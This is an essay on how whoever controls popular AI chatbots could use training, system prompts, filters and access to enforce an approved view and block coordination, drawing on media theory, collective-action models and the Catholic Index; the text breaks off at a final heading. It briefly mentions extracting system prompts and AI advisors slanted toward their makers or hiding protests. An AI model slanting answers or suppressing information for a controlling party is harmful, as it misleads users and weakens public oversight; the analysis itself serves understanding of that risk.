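# How Central Control of AI Answers and Coordination Could Concentrate Power

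## The concern and the terms needed to follow it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and people use them to look up facts, check rumours, draft messages and plan events. A few companies run the most popular ones. Some researchers worry that whoever controls these systems, whether a company, a government or a small group inside either, could gain or keep power by using them to impose one approved view and stop opponents from organising.

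The worry goes back at least to the Canadian historian Harold Innis, who tied political power to control of the dominant medium of communication decades before chatbots existed. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, compare today's AI companies with the Catholic Church of Galileo's time. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, treats biased AI advisors as one way a few people might escape scrutiny while they amass power.

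Stated in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Many people come to rely on a few AI systems to learn about the world, check claims and arrange joint action.
2. One party can alter the answers those systems give.
3. The alteration narrows what people believe, what they say in public or what they can organise around.
4. The resulting advantage protects the party that made the alteration.

Each step can fail on its own. People may use chatbots heavily for recipes and spreadsheets but still learn about politics from television. A company may be unable in practice to alter answers, because its staff would leak the change or its customers would move to a rival. An altered answer may persuade nobody, or it may make people careful in public without changing their private opinions. Control over information may also not be enough to keep anyone in office, because a government that has silenced its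 critics can still run out of money or lose the loyalty of its army. 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, thinks interference with people's understanding would probably not bring it about alone.

Belief, public speech and joint action also need to be considered separately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, a group can lose control because it receives distorted information or because its members cannot come together to choose goals. A censor who keeps well-informed people from finding one another may therefore have little need to change their beliefs.

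### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which it uses to calculate how likely each possible next word or word-fragment is, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This procedure does not require a list of approved facts. The answer depends on the parameters and the text fed in, and people can influence both.

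Training sets the parameters in stages, which Torkestani and Mansouri describe for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of word fragments. The resulting model can continue a sentence but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then on ratings of its own attempts.

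The finished model runs inside other software, which places a system prompt before the user's question. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions on matters such as tone, topics and sources, and users usually cannot see it. If the question calls for recent information, a search tool may fetch web pages and add passages from them to the model's input. After the model generates an answer, a filter may block or rewrite it before the user sees it. Torkestani and Mansouri regard such filters as a second layer of gatekeeping, on top of the choices made in training.

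### The control points

A control point is a place in an information system where one party can change what many others see or say. A chatbot has at least seven. The speeds below are order-of-magnitude estimates, since companies rarely publish such details.

| Control point | Who can change it | How fast | Can outsiders see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available text | Governments, publishers, website owners, organised propagandists | Months or years to reach a model through training | Partly: new text is public, but deletions are easy to miss |
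| Pretraining | The developer, which selects and weights the text | Months, usually with a new model | Rarely; most developers keep their data private |
| Post-training | The developer | Days to weeks | Only by testing answers before and after |
| System prompt | The operator: the developer, or a business that builds on its model | Minutes, for all users at once | Only if the operator publishes it or someone extracts it |
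| Search and retrieval | The company that runs the search tool; websites that admit or block it | Minutes to days | Partly: users may see links, but not the ranking rules |
| Output filters | The operator | Minutes to days | A blocked answer is visible, a rewritten one usually is not |
| Access to the service | The provider; a state that can block or license it | Minutes to days | Usually, at least to the people who lose access |

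A government without direct access to any of these can still pressure a company that has it. Speed matters because a slow change involves many people. A developer that wants to use pretraining to change a model's answers about an election has to wait for a new model, which many employees will work on. Editing the system prompt may need only one person with the right permissions.

Outsiders mostly have to infer a change from the answers. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginia voter reminds ChatGPT that it once declined to discuss politics with him, then spends hours going through his ballot with it. A new model, an edited system prompt, a looser filter or a differently worded question could each explain the difference, and he has no way to tell which. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do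 not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose sources.

A control point can be used for harmless reasons. Google turns off AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, for some queries about breaking news and shows original reporting instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). But a company could use the same kind of switch to keep a subject out of its answers.

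Some developers give up part of this control by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters they publish so that others can run and alter them. Someone who runs such a model on their own hardware can remove the system prompt and the filters, and no provider can cut off a copy already downloaded. But the effects of pretraining and post-training remain in the parameters until someone retrains the model.

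### Orthodoxy, bias and sameness

An orthodoxy is a set of claims that an authority treats as settled and enforces by penalty, exclusion or removal. Bias is a systematic tilt, which every chatbot's answers have and which may exist without anyone enforcing it. A majority opinion is what most people think, and it becomes an orthodoxy only if an authority starts to penalise or exclude those who disagree. Separate systems may also give much the same answer by accident, because their developers trained them on similar text with similar methods.

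Enforcement in a chatbot can target the claim rather than the person. Post-training or a filter removes the claim from the answers, and the user who asked gets at most a refusal. This still meets the definition of orthodoxy if an authority has decided that the claim must not appear. Torkestani and Mansouri use the word more loosely when they warn of a "digital orthodoxy". Some of what they describe fits the strict sense, such as platforms removing posts or suspending accounts to enforce a rule about acceptable claims. Their finding that African dialects make up less than 1% of training text doesn't fit, because it shows a bias, perhaps a serious one, but no authority has declared anything settled.

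The distinction can be hard to draw from answers alone. Mehmeti (2026), in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, describes a 2025 study in which her team gave 100 standardised prompts, many about Kosovo and the Western Balkans, to ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice. ChatGPT and DeepSeek often produced very similar wording. Since the two products come from rival countries, overlapping training text seems a more likely cause than a common authority, although the study did not test this. Alice had the most refusals, evasions and ideological deviations. Given the same English prompts, it replied in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others.

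An enforced political line could produce that pattern, but so could cautious engineering or a weaker model. Mehmeti adds that the research does not establish direct coordination between developers and political actors. Calling Alice's answers an orthodoxy would require knowing who set the limits and how they enforced them.

Bias can still do harm. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI advisor might favour the company that built it because the company trained it to, or because nobody thought about how the training could skew it. Users would receive the same slanted advice either way, but accidental bias may be easier to fix because a careless developer may welcome a correction that a deliberate one would resist.

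### How far people rely on chatbots

OpenAI reported "our collective 1.2B weekly users" in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026), without separating ChatGPT from its other products. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 also puts ChatGPT above a billion weekly users in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. In the United States, about half of adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

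ChatGPT is the clear leader among consumers, but it has several sizeable rivals. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. In an undated post from when it had 900 million weekly users by its own count, OpenAI claimed that people spend four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, though the company has an obvious interest in that number. TVN24 reports a billion monthly users for the Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI, but monthly totals include occasional users whom a weekly count misses, so these figures cannot be used to rank the apps against ChatGPT.

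Business use is concentrated in a different way. Ramp, a company that handles spending for US firms, tracks which of its customers pay for AI. According to its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, 55.9% of them paid at least one AI provider in September 2026, with 43.8% paying Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and 40.6% paying OpenAI. At least 28.5% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the firms that paid for AI. Ramp adds that switching between models is getting easier. The data cover only Ramp's customers, a sample of more than 85,000 businesses according to Benaich (2026), *AI adoption in 2026*. Still, they suggest that many firms already have a second supplier to turn to if the first one's answers become unacceptable.

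Far fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute (2026) bases its annual report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the report's chapter on chatbots, 10% used them for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Social media and video networks reached 54%, television 52% and news organisations' own sites and apps 51%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Press Gazette (2026) reports that chatbot use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

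But two details in the Reuters Institute data support the concern. In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. And a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, a use that ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak. A person who relies on a chatbot to decide which other sources to believe is more exposed to control over its answers than someone who reads it alongside those sources.

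An even smaller share of US adults, 8%, said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of that group, 71% were checking things they had heard elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

These surveys probably understate exposure, because they count people who choose to open a chatbot. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, that 60% of Americans read AI-written summaries in search results, while nearly 10% use chatbots for news. The estimate is second-hand, and people who read a summary are relying on AI less than people who ask it for advice. Even with this wider exposure, the first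 step of the argument holds far better today for general use than for political information, where it is mainly a forecast.

### Four questions for each case

Chatbots are too new to show how the whole sequence plays out, so much of the evidence has to come from older media and from partial cases. The same four questions make them comparable:

- Who controlled what? A printing licence, a telegraph line and a system prompt give their holders different powers, and the formal owner may not be the one who decides.
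- What did they suppress or promote? Removing a claim, burying it and flooding people with a rival claim leave different traces.
- Did beliefs change, or only public speech and joint action? Silence can look like agreement from outside, and a regime that mistakes one for the other may be weaker than it appears.
- What limited the control? Smuggled books, rival suppliers, courts and plain incompetence have all done so at one time or another.

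## Theories of how control of information becomes power

The argument that control of information brings power rests on theories much older than chatbots. Some concern how one group comes to control a medium, and whether that group can then know enough to rule. Others concern how people who dislike a government succeed or fail at acting together against it.

### Innis and the monopoly of knowledge

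Innis (1949), in *The Bias of Communication*, argued that stone and clay carry knowledge well over time because they last for centuries, though they are hard to move, while papyrus and paper carry it well over distance because they are light. A society that relies heavily on durable media develops a lasting emphasis, which he called a bias, on continuity and religion, while one that relies heavily on light media develops a bias towards territory and administration. In *Empire and Communications* (1950), he argued that durable media favour decentralised, hierarchical institutions, while light media favour central government over wide areas. Empires tended to flourish when a second medium offset the bias of the first. media-studies.ca's *Harold Adams Innis* points out that weight does little to separate parchment from papyrus, and that it is more useful to ask whether a message survives transmission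 over time or over space.

A group that controls the dominant medium holds a monopoly of knowledge. In Egypt, the monopoly rested on a script so difficult that few people other than priests and scribes could read or write it. Innis thought this monopoly resisted demands for change and eventually destroyed the empire. In medieval Europe, monasteries held a similar position through their control of parchment. When parchment volumes replaced papyrus rolls, someone had to copy every text worth keeping, and the copyists favoured Christian works and neglected pagan ones. Innis called this a thorough system of censorship, although a text could disappear without anyone banning it.

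A developer that selects text for pretraining decides what to carry over into a new medium, as scribes did when they chose which rolls to copy. The comparison is loose, because a web page left out of the training data stays online, whereas a roll that nobody copied eventually rotted. It would be closer if people stopped visiting web pages and asked only the model.

Such a monopoly becomes entrenched partly because people who have spent years mastering a script or building an institution around it have a strong reason to defend it. Comor (2017), in *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge*, draws a second reason from Innis's contrast between power and knowledge. Rulers reward knowledge that helps them administer and control, but neglect the critical and creative thinking they will need when conditions change. The monopoly also affects which questions seem worth asking, and Comor stresses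 that its influence can extend to a society's most radical critics as well as its elites.

A monopoly of knowledge is a broader concept than an orthodoxy because nobody has to enforce it, and the people who benefit from it may have the same blind spots as everyone else. A company whose chatbot most people consulted could hold such a monopoly without ordering any answers changed.

Challengers tend to appear where the monopoly is weak. Innis traced the alphabet to Semitic peoples on the fringes of Egypt, who could borrow the simplest Egyptian signs and drop the rest. Phoenician traders perfected a set of 22 consonants that suited commerce. Much later, guilds of copyists dominated book production in Europe's large cities, and high prices for large books encouraged attempts to reproduce them by machine. Printing arose in Germany, where the copyists had less influence and political division made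 controls easier to evade. When France restricted publishing, printers moved to Switzerland and the Netherlands and smuggled books back. The French state also encouraged paper exports, which in effect subsidised the foreign presses.

In each of these cases the challengers had materials, a market, and a place to work beyond the incumbent's reach. Open-weight models give today's outsiders some of this, but training a leading model from scratch is expensive, so most outsiders depend on a well-funded company to release one.

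New media also brought new monopolies. Papyrus supported the Roman bureaucracy, parchment the monasteries, and paper the copyist guilds. Breaking one monopoly therefore does not guarantee that the next medium will stay open.

Critics have charged Innis with technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change by itself. Some of his sentences can be read that way, such as his claim that the telegraph contributed to the outbreak of the American Civil War by destroying the monopoly of political centres. Comor answers that Innis described tendencies, writing that media "favour" or "emphasize" certain arrangements. Comor adds that a widely used medium does not produce a monopoly by itself, although a monopoly would be hard to sustain without such a medium. Media-studies.ca also rejects the label, because Innis thought that social conditions encourage new media, which then affect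 society in turn.

Innis's own examples support this defence. Paper helped scholar-officials in China keep control of administration, while in Europe it weakened the monasteries and helped merchants, lawyers and cities. Its effects differed because scripts and institutions differed. But if the same medium can strengthen one elite and undermine another, knowing that a medium is dominant is little help in predicting who will gain from it. Innis's work is more useful for suggesting that researchers examine the skills, materials and institutions behind a medium than for predicting what will happen.

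### Can the centre know enough to rule?

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives a reason to doubt that central control can work well. Economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner believed that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently, and Hayek replied that no board could get that information. Much of it is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which ship has room for more cargo or which warehouse has stock to cover a shortage. People often can't put such knowledge into words, and it goes out of date quickly. Statistics don't solve the problem, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

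Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices convey what that person needs to know about the wider economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. Applied to politics, the argument suggests that a government could control every newspaper and still govern badly. Censorship may even make it govern worse, because officials and citizens who fear punishment will stop reporting bad news.

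Governments have often ruled without such knowledge, however. The political scientist James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how they simplify society so that central officials can understand it. Officials imposed fixed surnames, standard measures and uniform land registers, which made it easier to tax and conscript people. The book's best-known example is German forestry, in which foresters from the late eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce that they could count and harvest easily. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did poorly, because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile.

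Scott's account changes what follows from Hayek's, because a ruler who cannot gather local knowledge may reshape people's lives so that less of it seems necessary. The ruler's ignorance then makes their rule more destructive, but not necessarily shorter. Scott thought the worst disasters also required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist its plans.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's obstacle to central control. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, each of whom works with an asset such as a café. Who owns the assets affects how hard people try. A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if negotiations with headquarters fail, so she has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes. In Hayek's case, where that knowledge cannot be passed on, the café is worth little to headquarters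 without her, and local ownership produces more value overall.

AI changes it in two ways. It can turn some local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, for instance by learning from sales records or from transcripts of skilled workers. It can also increase how much of that data headquarters can process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive a condition under which central ownership produces more value:

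λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of managers, each with one asset, and K is the number of assets that headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could realise alone. With ten managers and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can process only two assets, but only about 1.24 if it can process all ten. Greater processing capacity could therefore make centralisation worthwhile even where coordination brings modest gains. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be worthwhile when λ is lower.

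Retail chains centralised decisions well before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987 and gave central managers control over what each store stocked. These examples show that firms centralise when information travels more easily, but not how far AI will take the process.

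Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could work against centralisation. AI systems may handle rare situations badly, some decisions have to be made faster than a distant centre can respond, and laws may require local human judgment. Local managers may also no longer need headquarters if its expertise becomes easy to copy.

This argument is harder to apply to governments than to firms. The paper warns that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power, but its formal result is about which ownership arrangement produces the most value. A sales record is fairly reliable because the customer has paid. Citizens who fear their government have reasons to mislead it, and better processing will not recover an opinion that nobody has expressed. The government might infer such opinions from private messages or chatbot conversations, which is one reason access to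 those records would matter politically, but people who knew about the surveillance could change what they typed.

### Why unhappy people may do nothing

The economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how a government can look popular when it isn't. Social or political pressure can lead people to publicly state views they don't hold, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Someone who privately dislikes the government may praise it to keep her job. Her neighbours hear the praise, overestimate how alone they would be in dissenting, and praise the government too, which adds to the pressure on everyone else.

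Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many dissidents. The governments had less support than they seemed to, and once some people began to protest openly, others found it safer to join them. He also thought that public silence could eventually affect belief. If people are afraid to voice an objection, younger people may never hear it or think of it themselves. Control over speech can thus slowly become control over belief, without persuading anyone who already disagrees.

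*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains how such a protest spreads. It defines a person's threshold as the proportion of a group she would have to see join before she joined. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the harms for her. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will act alone, while a cautious person may wait for 80% or 90% of the group to join.

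Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the instigator still starts, but nobody is willing to join a single protester, so the protest ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two groups hold almost the same opinions. Yet an observer would probably describe the first group as furious and the second as content, apart from one eccentric.

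A government that wants to prevent protest may therefore not need to change the minds of the other 99 people. It could make one early joiner slightly more cautious, or hide the instigator so that nobody knows there is anyone to join. An AI system that left reports of small protests out of its answers might hide the instigator from many users at once. But the government also faces the opposite risk, because one slightly bolder person would bring everyone out.

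The example exaggerates how fragile protests are because it puts exactly one person at each step. If two people had a threshold of 1, losing one of them would make no difference. The example also assumes that people can watch each other but not talk. In the second group, two people have a threshold of 2. If they can talk and trust each other, they can agree to join the instigator together. Each then has two companions, and the three protesters are enough to bring in the person with threshold 3, and so on until all 100 are protesting. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues more generally in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999) that the great influence of early joiners in Granovetter's model depends heavily on the assumption that communication runs only one way.

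The two people need common knowledge, meaning something everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. Even if both are willing to go, one may stay home if she doubts that the other is willing, or that the other knows she is willing. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe argued that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts create common knowledge because people in the audience know that others are watching too. Private letters with the same news could inform just as many people, but each reader would be unsure whether the others knew it.

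A chatbot answers each user privately, so users cannot see what others have been told. Even if it truthfully told a million people that an election result was false, none of them would know from the answer alone how many others had read it. A shift from broadcasts and public posts to private answers could therefore make joint action harder, even without censorship. The size of this effect is uncertain, because users can still share answers and a well-known story may become common knowledge in other ways.

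Common knowledge also helps explain why censors may tolerate complaints but remove calls to gather, as researchers have found in China. It helps explain why military plotters seize radio stations too, which Naunihal Singh attributes to the need to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded.

### Edmond's model of propaganda

In Granovetter's model, protesters can see how many others have joined. In reality, people often have to decide before they can see this, with only a rough idea of how strong the government is, and the government can try to mislead them. The economist Chris Edmond modelled this situation in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013).

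The players are a regime and many citizens. Only the regime knows its own strength. It falls if the share of citizens who join an uprising exceeds that strength, so a regime with a strength of 0.3 falls if more than 30% take part. Joining leaves a citizen worse off unless the uprising succeeds, so each citizen has to guess both how strong the regime is and what the others will do.

Each citizen guesses the regime's strength from a signal that combines its true strength, any exaggeration the regime has added, and a random error that differs from person to person. Exaggerating takes resources, and the more the regime exaggerates, the more it uses. Citizens know that the regime may be exaggerating, but they cannot subtract the exaggeration because its size depends on the strength they are trying to estimate. A high signal could come from a strong regime or from a weaker one that has used a lot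 of propaganda.

Edmond showed that the game has only one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by acting differently. Citizens join the uprising if their reading of the regime's strength falls below a certain cutoff, and the regime falls if its true strength is below another. A regime that is going to fall anyway doesn't spend money on propaganda. Propaganda is most valuable to a regime that can only just survive by using it.

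One surprising result is that, if the number of signals stays fixed, making each signal precise enough makes the regime harder to overthrow. When people's readings of the regime's strength are scattered, a little exaggeration still leaves many with low readings, and they join the revolt. When readings are tightly clustered, the same exaggeration can move nearly everyone above the cutoff at which people stop joining. Precise information therefore doesn't protect people if the regime can alter it at the source. A popular chatbot that gave all its users much the same confident answer would come close to this situation.

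Adding more information sources gives citizens more information in total, but it also gives the regime more sources to manipulate. Edmond found that more sources make the regime easier to overthrow unless control has strong economies of scale, meaning that manipulating many sources takes little more effort than manipulating one.

If bribing one newspaper editor costs $10,000 a month and every newspaper has its own editor and printer, slanting five papers costs about $50,000 a month and slanting fifty costs about $500,000. At some point the regime can't afford to bribe them all, and new papers weaken its position. But if all the papers use one printer whose owner obeys the government, a single payment may cover all of them. Additional papers then make the message look better supported at almost no extra cost to the regime. Propaganda becomes more effective, much as it does when the number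 of sources is fixed and their signals become more precise.

This result is probably the most useful one for judging AI, because the number of chatbots, news apps and search tools is a poor measure of how hard they are to control. If they all run on one company's model, a change in its post-training could affect every one of them. A market with three independent suppliers may therefore be harder to control than one with thirty products built on the same supplier's model. But if one government licenses all the developers, a single regulation could affect every product even if the models are trained separately.

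Edmond's model simplifies a good deal. Its citizens choose once, whereas real protesters usually watch what happens and decide again the next day. The model's citizens cannot talk to each other, and they reason carefully about how much the regime might exaggerate, which real people may not do. They learn only about the regime's strength, so the model leaves out whether propaganda changes what people want. The model also cannot be used to measure how strong the economies of scale are in any real media system.

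### How much safety five sources give

When news sources share a supplier, they can be much more likely to all come under outside control. Suppose people have five news sources, and in a given period each has a 0.2 probability of capture, meaning that a government or other group gains the power to decide what it publishes on some political question. If the captures are independent, the probability that all five happen is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032 (about one in 3,000). If all five sources depend entirely on one AI model with the same 0.2 probability of capture, the probability of losing all five is 0.2, which is 625 times higher.

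Independence here means that the capture of one source does not change the probability that the others are captured. Sources are not independent if they share an owner, a major advertiser, a supplier or a government that can threaten them all. They are also not independent if capturing one makes it easier to capture the rest, as when a ruler uses one captured television channel to discredit the others.

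Even a small shared risk can make losing every source much more likely. Suppose there is a 0.05 probability of a licensing law that captures all five sources at once, and that without the law each source faces a separate risk just large enough to keep its overall probability of capture at 0.2. Each source is individually as safe as before, but the probability of losing all five rises to about 0.05, more than 150 times what it would be if the risks were independent.

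| Arrangement | Probability that all five sources are captured | Probability that at least one is captured |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 0.00032 | 0.67 |
| Five sources with a 0.05 shared risk | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| Five sources that depend on one model | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last column shows a disadvantage of having many sources. With five independent sources, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one is captured and may mislead its readers. But the others can expose it, and people who want to organise against the government still have somewhere to do so. This helps only if readers can find an uncaptured source and have some reason to trust it over the captured ones.

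The figure of 0.2 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. A shared model's probability of capture may also differ from a single newspaper's. A government would probably put more effort into capturing a model behind five news sources because it is a more valuable target, but the model's developer may have better lawyers and more outsiders checking its answers. The shared model would be as safe against total capture as five independent sources only if its own probability of capture were 0.00032, which no company could easily demonstrate.

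## The Catholic Index of Prohibited Books

From 1559 to 1966, the Roman Catholic Church maintained an Index of Prohibited Books, a list of works that Catholics could not print, sell or read without permission. It fits the strict definition of an orthodoxy, because the Church decided which claims were settled and punished people who spread contrary ones. But the printing presses it was trying to control had many owners. As Innis described, printing had broken the monasteries' hold on books, and many of the presses were in towns with Protestant rulers.

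### How the Index worked

Several other authorities published lists before Rome did. The University of Paris issued one in 1544, and the University of Louvain followed in 1546 on the orders of the emperor Charles V. Portugal, Venice and Spain had their own by 1551. Pope Paul IV's list of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. *Freedom of the Press?* (2018), by the economists Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, reports that more than half of these contained nothing against religion but were written by people who had left the Catholic faith. Printers and scholars objected, and in 1564 a papal commission issued a revised list that drew on work by the Council of Trent, an assembly of bishops. A permanent body in Rome, the Congregation of the Index, maintained the list from 1571.

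The 1564 list came with ten rules, which the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Council of Trent* gives in English. Before printing any text, printers had to submit it to papal officials in Rome, or to the bishop and inquisitor elsewhere. The examiner kept a copy signed by the author, and the examiner's written approval appeared at the front of the book. Inspectors had to visit printing houses and bookshops often. Each bookseller needed a signed list of stock and could sell nothing else without permission. Anyone who brought books into a city had to report them, and heirs had to show the inspectors any books they inherited. Reading a heretic's book brought immediate excommunication, which cut the reader off from the Church's sacraments.

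The rules therefore required checks from the manuscript through to the books a reader left at death. Every town with a press or a bookshop needed people to carry them out.

Catholics needed some of the banned books, because Protestants had written some of the best works on medicine and natural history. The Church therefore granted licences to read them. The historian Hannah Marcus (2020) writes in *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books* that in 1558 Paul IV's physician told a colleague that nobody could read Conrad Gessner's forthcoming book on fish without a licence from the inquisitors.

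The Church also allowed expurgation, which meant removing the offending passages so that the rest of a book could circulate. Owners often did this themselves. Marcus describes a copy of Gessner's *History of Animals* whose owner, a reader in Pisa, turned the letters of Gessner's name into nonsense characters, erased the names of Luther and Erasmus, and wrote inside that the local inquisitor's order allowed people to read the book. Other owners glued paper over passages or cut out pages.

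The censors needed medical knowledge to decide what to remove from medical books, so they recruited physicians and relied on their judgment, even though they were trying to control what physicians read. The Times Higher Education book review *Forbidden Knowledge, by Hannah Marcus* calls the resulting process "leaky" and notes that the censorship work strengthened the physicians' professional standing.

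### Enforcement from state to state

The pope claimed that the Index bound all Catholics, but in practice it needed the support of local rulers. Portugal, Bavaria and what is now Belgium adopted the 1564 rules by royal edict. France and most of Germany did not accept them.

The Spanish Inquisition, which answered to the crown, kept a separate list that grew from 72 pages in 1559 to more than a thousand in 1632. The University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to Inquisition Censorship documents* doubts that local inquisitors regularly looked through such large volumes when they inspected a shop or a ship. Between editions, the Inquisition posted edicts on church walls. Many people who saw them could not read and were unlikely to come across a banned book, so the edicts probably mattered more as a reminder that the Inquisition was watching. Some edicts were openly political, such as one issued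 in Mexico in 1655 that banned news of rebellions in Catalonia.

### Effects on printing

Becker and colleagues measured what happened to authors after they appeared on a list. They took 2,118 authors from a modern compilation of the sixteenth-century lists and looked for them in a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. Listed authors wrote 13.5% of these editions.

The study then compared listed and unlisted authors before and after each list appeared, in cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it. For example, if listed authors' chance of appearing in print fell from 6% to 4% while unlisted authors stayed at 6%, the estimated effect would be a fall of two percentage points. The study also adjusted for lasting differences between authors and between cities, and for changes in the total amount of printing.

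Before the Paris list, a typical listed author had a 6.6% chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. The list reduced this by about 1.5 percentage points, or 23%. The estimates for Louvain and Venice are similar, but those for Portugal, Antwerp and Munich are too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the main comparison, which covers three decades on either side of each list. The draft's introduction mentions a fall of more than two-thirds in the number of books by banned authors after the Paris list, but its main estimates are much smaller.

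The effects were larger inside the state that issued the list:

| List | Chance of printing before, inside the state | Estimated fall | Chance of printing before, elsewhere within 500 km | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 6.5% | 2.1 points | 6.6% | 1.3 points |
| Louvain, 1546 | 3.6% | 2.5 points | 6.8% | 1.0 point |
| Venice, 1549 | 3.2% | 3.0 points | 6.1% | 1.2 points |
| Parma, 1580 | 0.8% | 0.7 points | 2.8% | 0.5 points |

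In Venetian territory, the estimated fall in the chance of printing is nearly as large as the original chance, although the margin of error is wide. Becker and colleagues conclude that lists worked only within their own jurisdictions. That conclusion is too strong, because these four lists also show some effect elsewhere, though the evidence for Louvain is weak.

The lists hurt printers as well as authors. For five of the seven lists tested, printers who had previously published the listed authors became roughly 30% to 50% less likely to print anything at all, which suggests that some went out of business. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, makes a similar comparison in Venice, where censorship was light until 1547, and also points to a fall in publication.

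The lists alone may not explain these figures. Listed and unlisted authors might already have been following different trends before the lists appeared. Becker and colleagues found this problem for Parma, but not for Paris, Louvain or Venice. Authors might also lose readers as they age, regardless of censorship, but adjusting for the year each author first appeared in print barely changes the results.

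Other problems are harder to remove. Paris, Louvain and Venice issued their lists within five years of one another, and the areas studied overlap, so an estimate for one list may include the effects of others. If printers replaced banned authors with permitted ones, the comparison group gained from the ban, and the gap between the groups overstates the loss. A printer who left his name and city off a banned book may also be missing from the catalogue, so some of the measured fall could be concealment.

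### Effects on cities and scholars

Becker and colleagues also asked whether censorship drove talented people away. They combined the printing data with the places of birth and death of about 32,000 notable people. Cities that printed more banned books in one decade attracted more notable migrants in the next, even after adjusting for the total number of books printed. But the link is small, with about 3% more migrants for each doubling of the number of banned books. It may not be causal, since a ruler who tolerated banned books may have attracted scholars in other ways, such as by protecting them from arrest.

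*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) studied members of Italian universities and academies. The median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications in 1470–1539 but 27 in 1680–1749, counting every edition in modern library catalogues. Across Europe as a whole, the median barely changed, from 53 to 51.

To estimate how much of this decline censorship caused, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which new authors learn from the books left by the previous generation. Banning a book removes it from that stock and makes unorthodox work less attractive to the next generation. In the model, censoring 18% of unorthodox books was enough to reduce the share of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29% over about two centuries. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher,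 which is not the same as 43% more publications. About half of the effect came from people moving into safer subjects.

The 43% figure depends on the model, which cannot include every other cause of Italy's decline. It does include falling incomes, which had an effect about a quarter as large as that of censorship. The move into safer subjects is one way censorship could slowly affect belief, as Kuran expected. An astronomer might keep his views while his best students chose other subjects.

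### Where control failed

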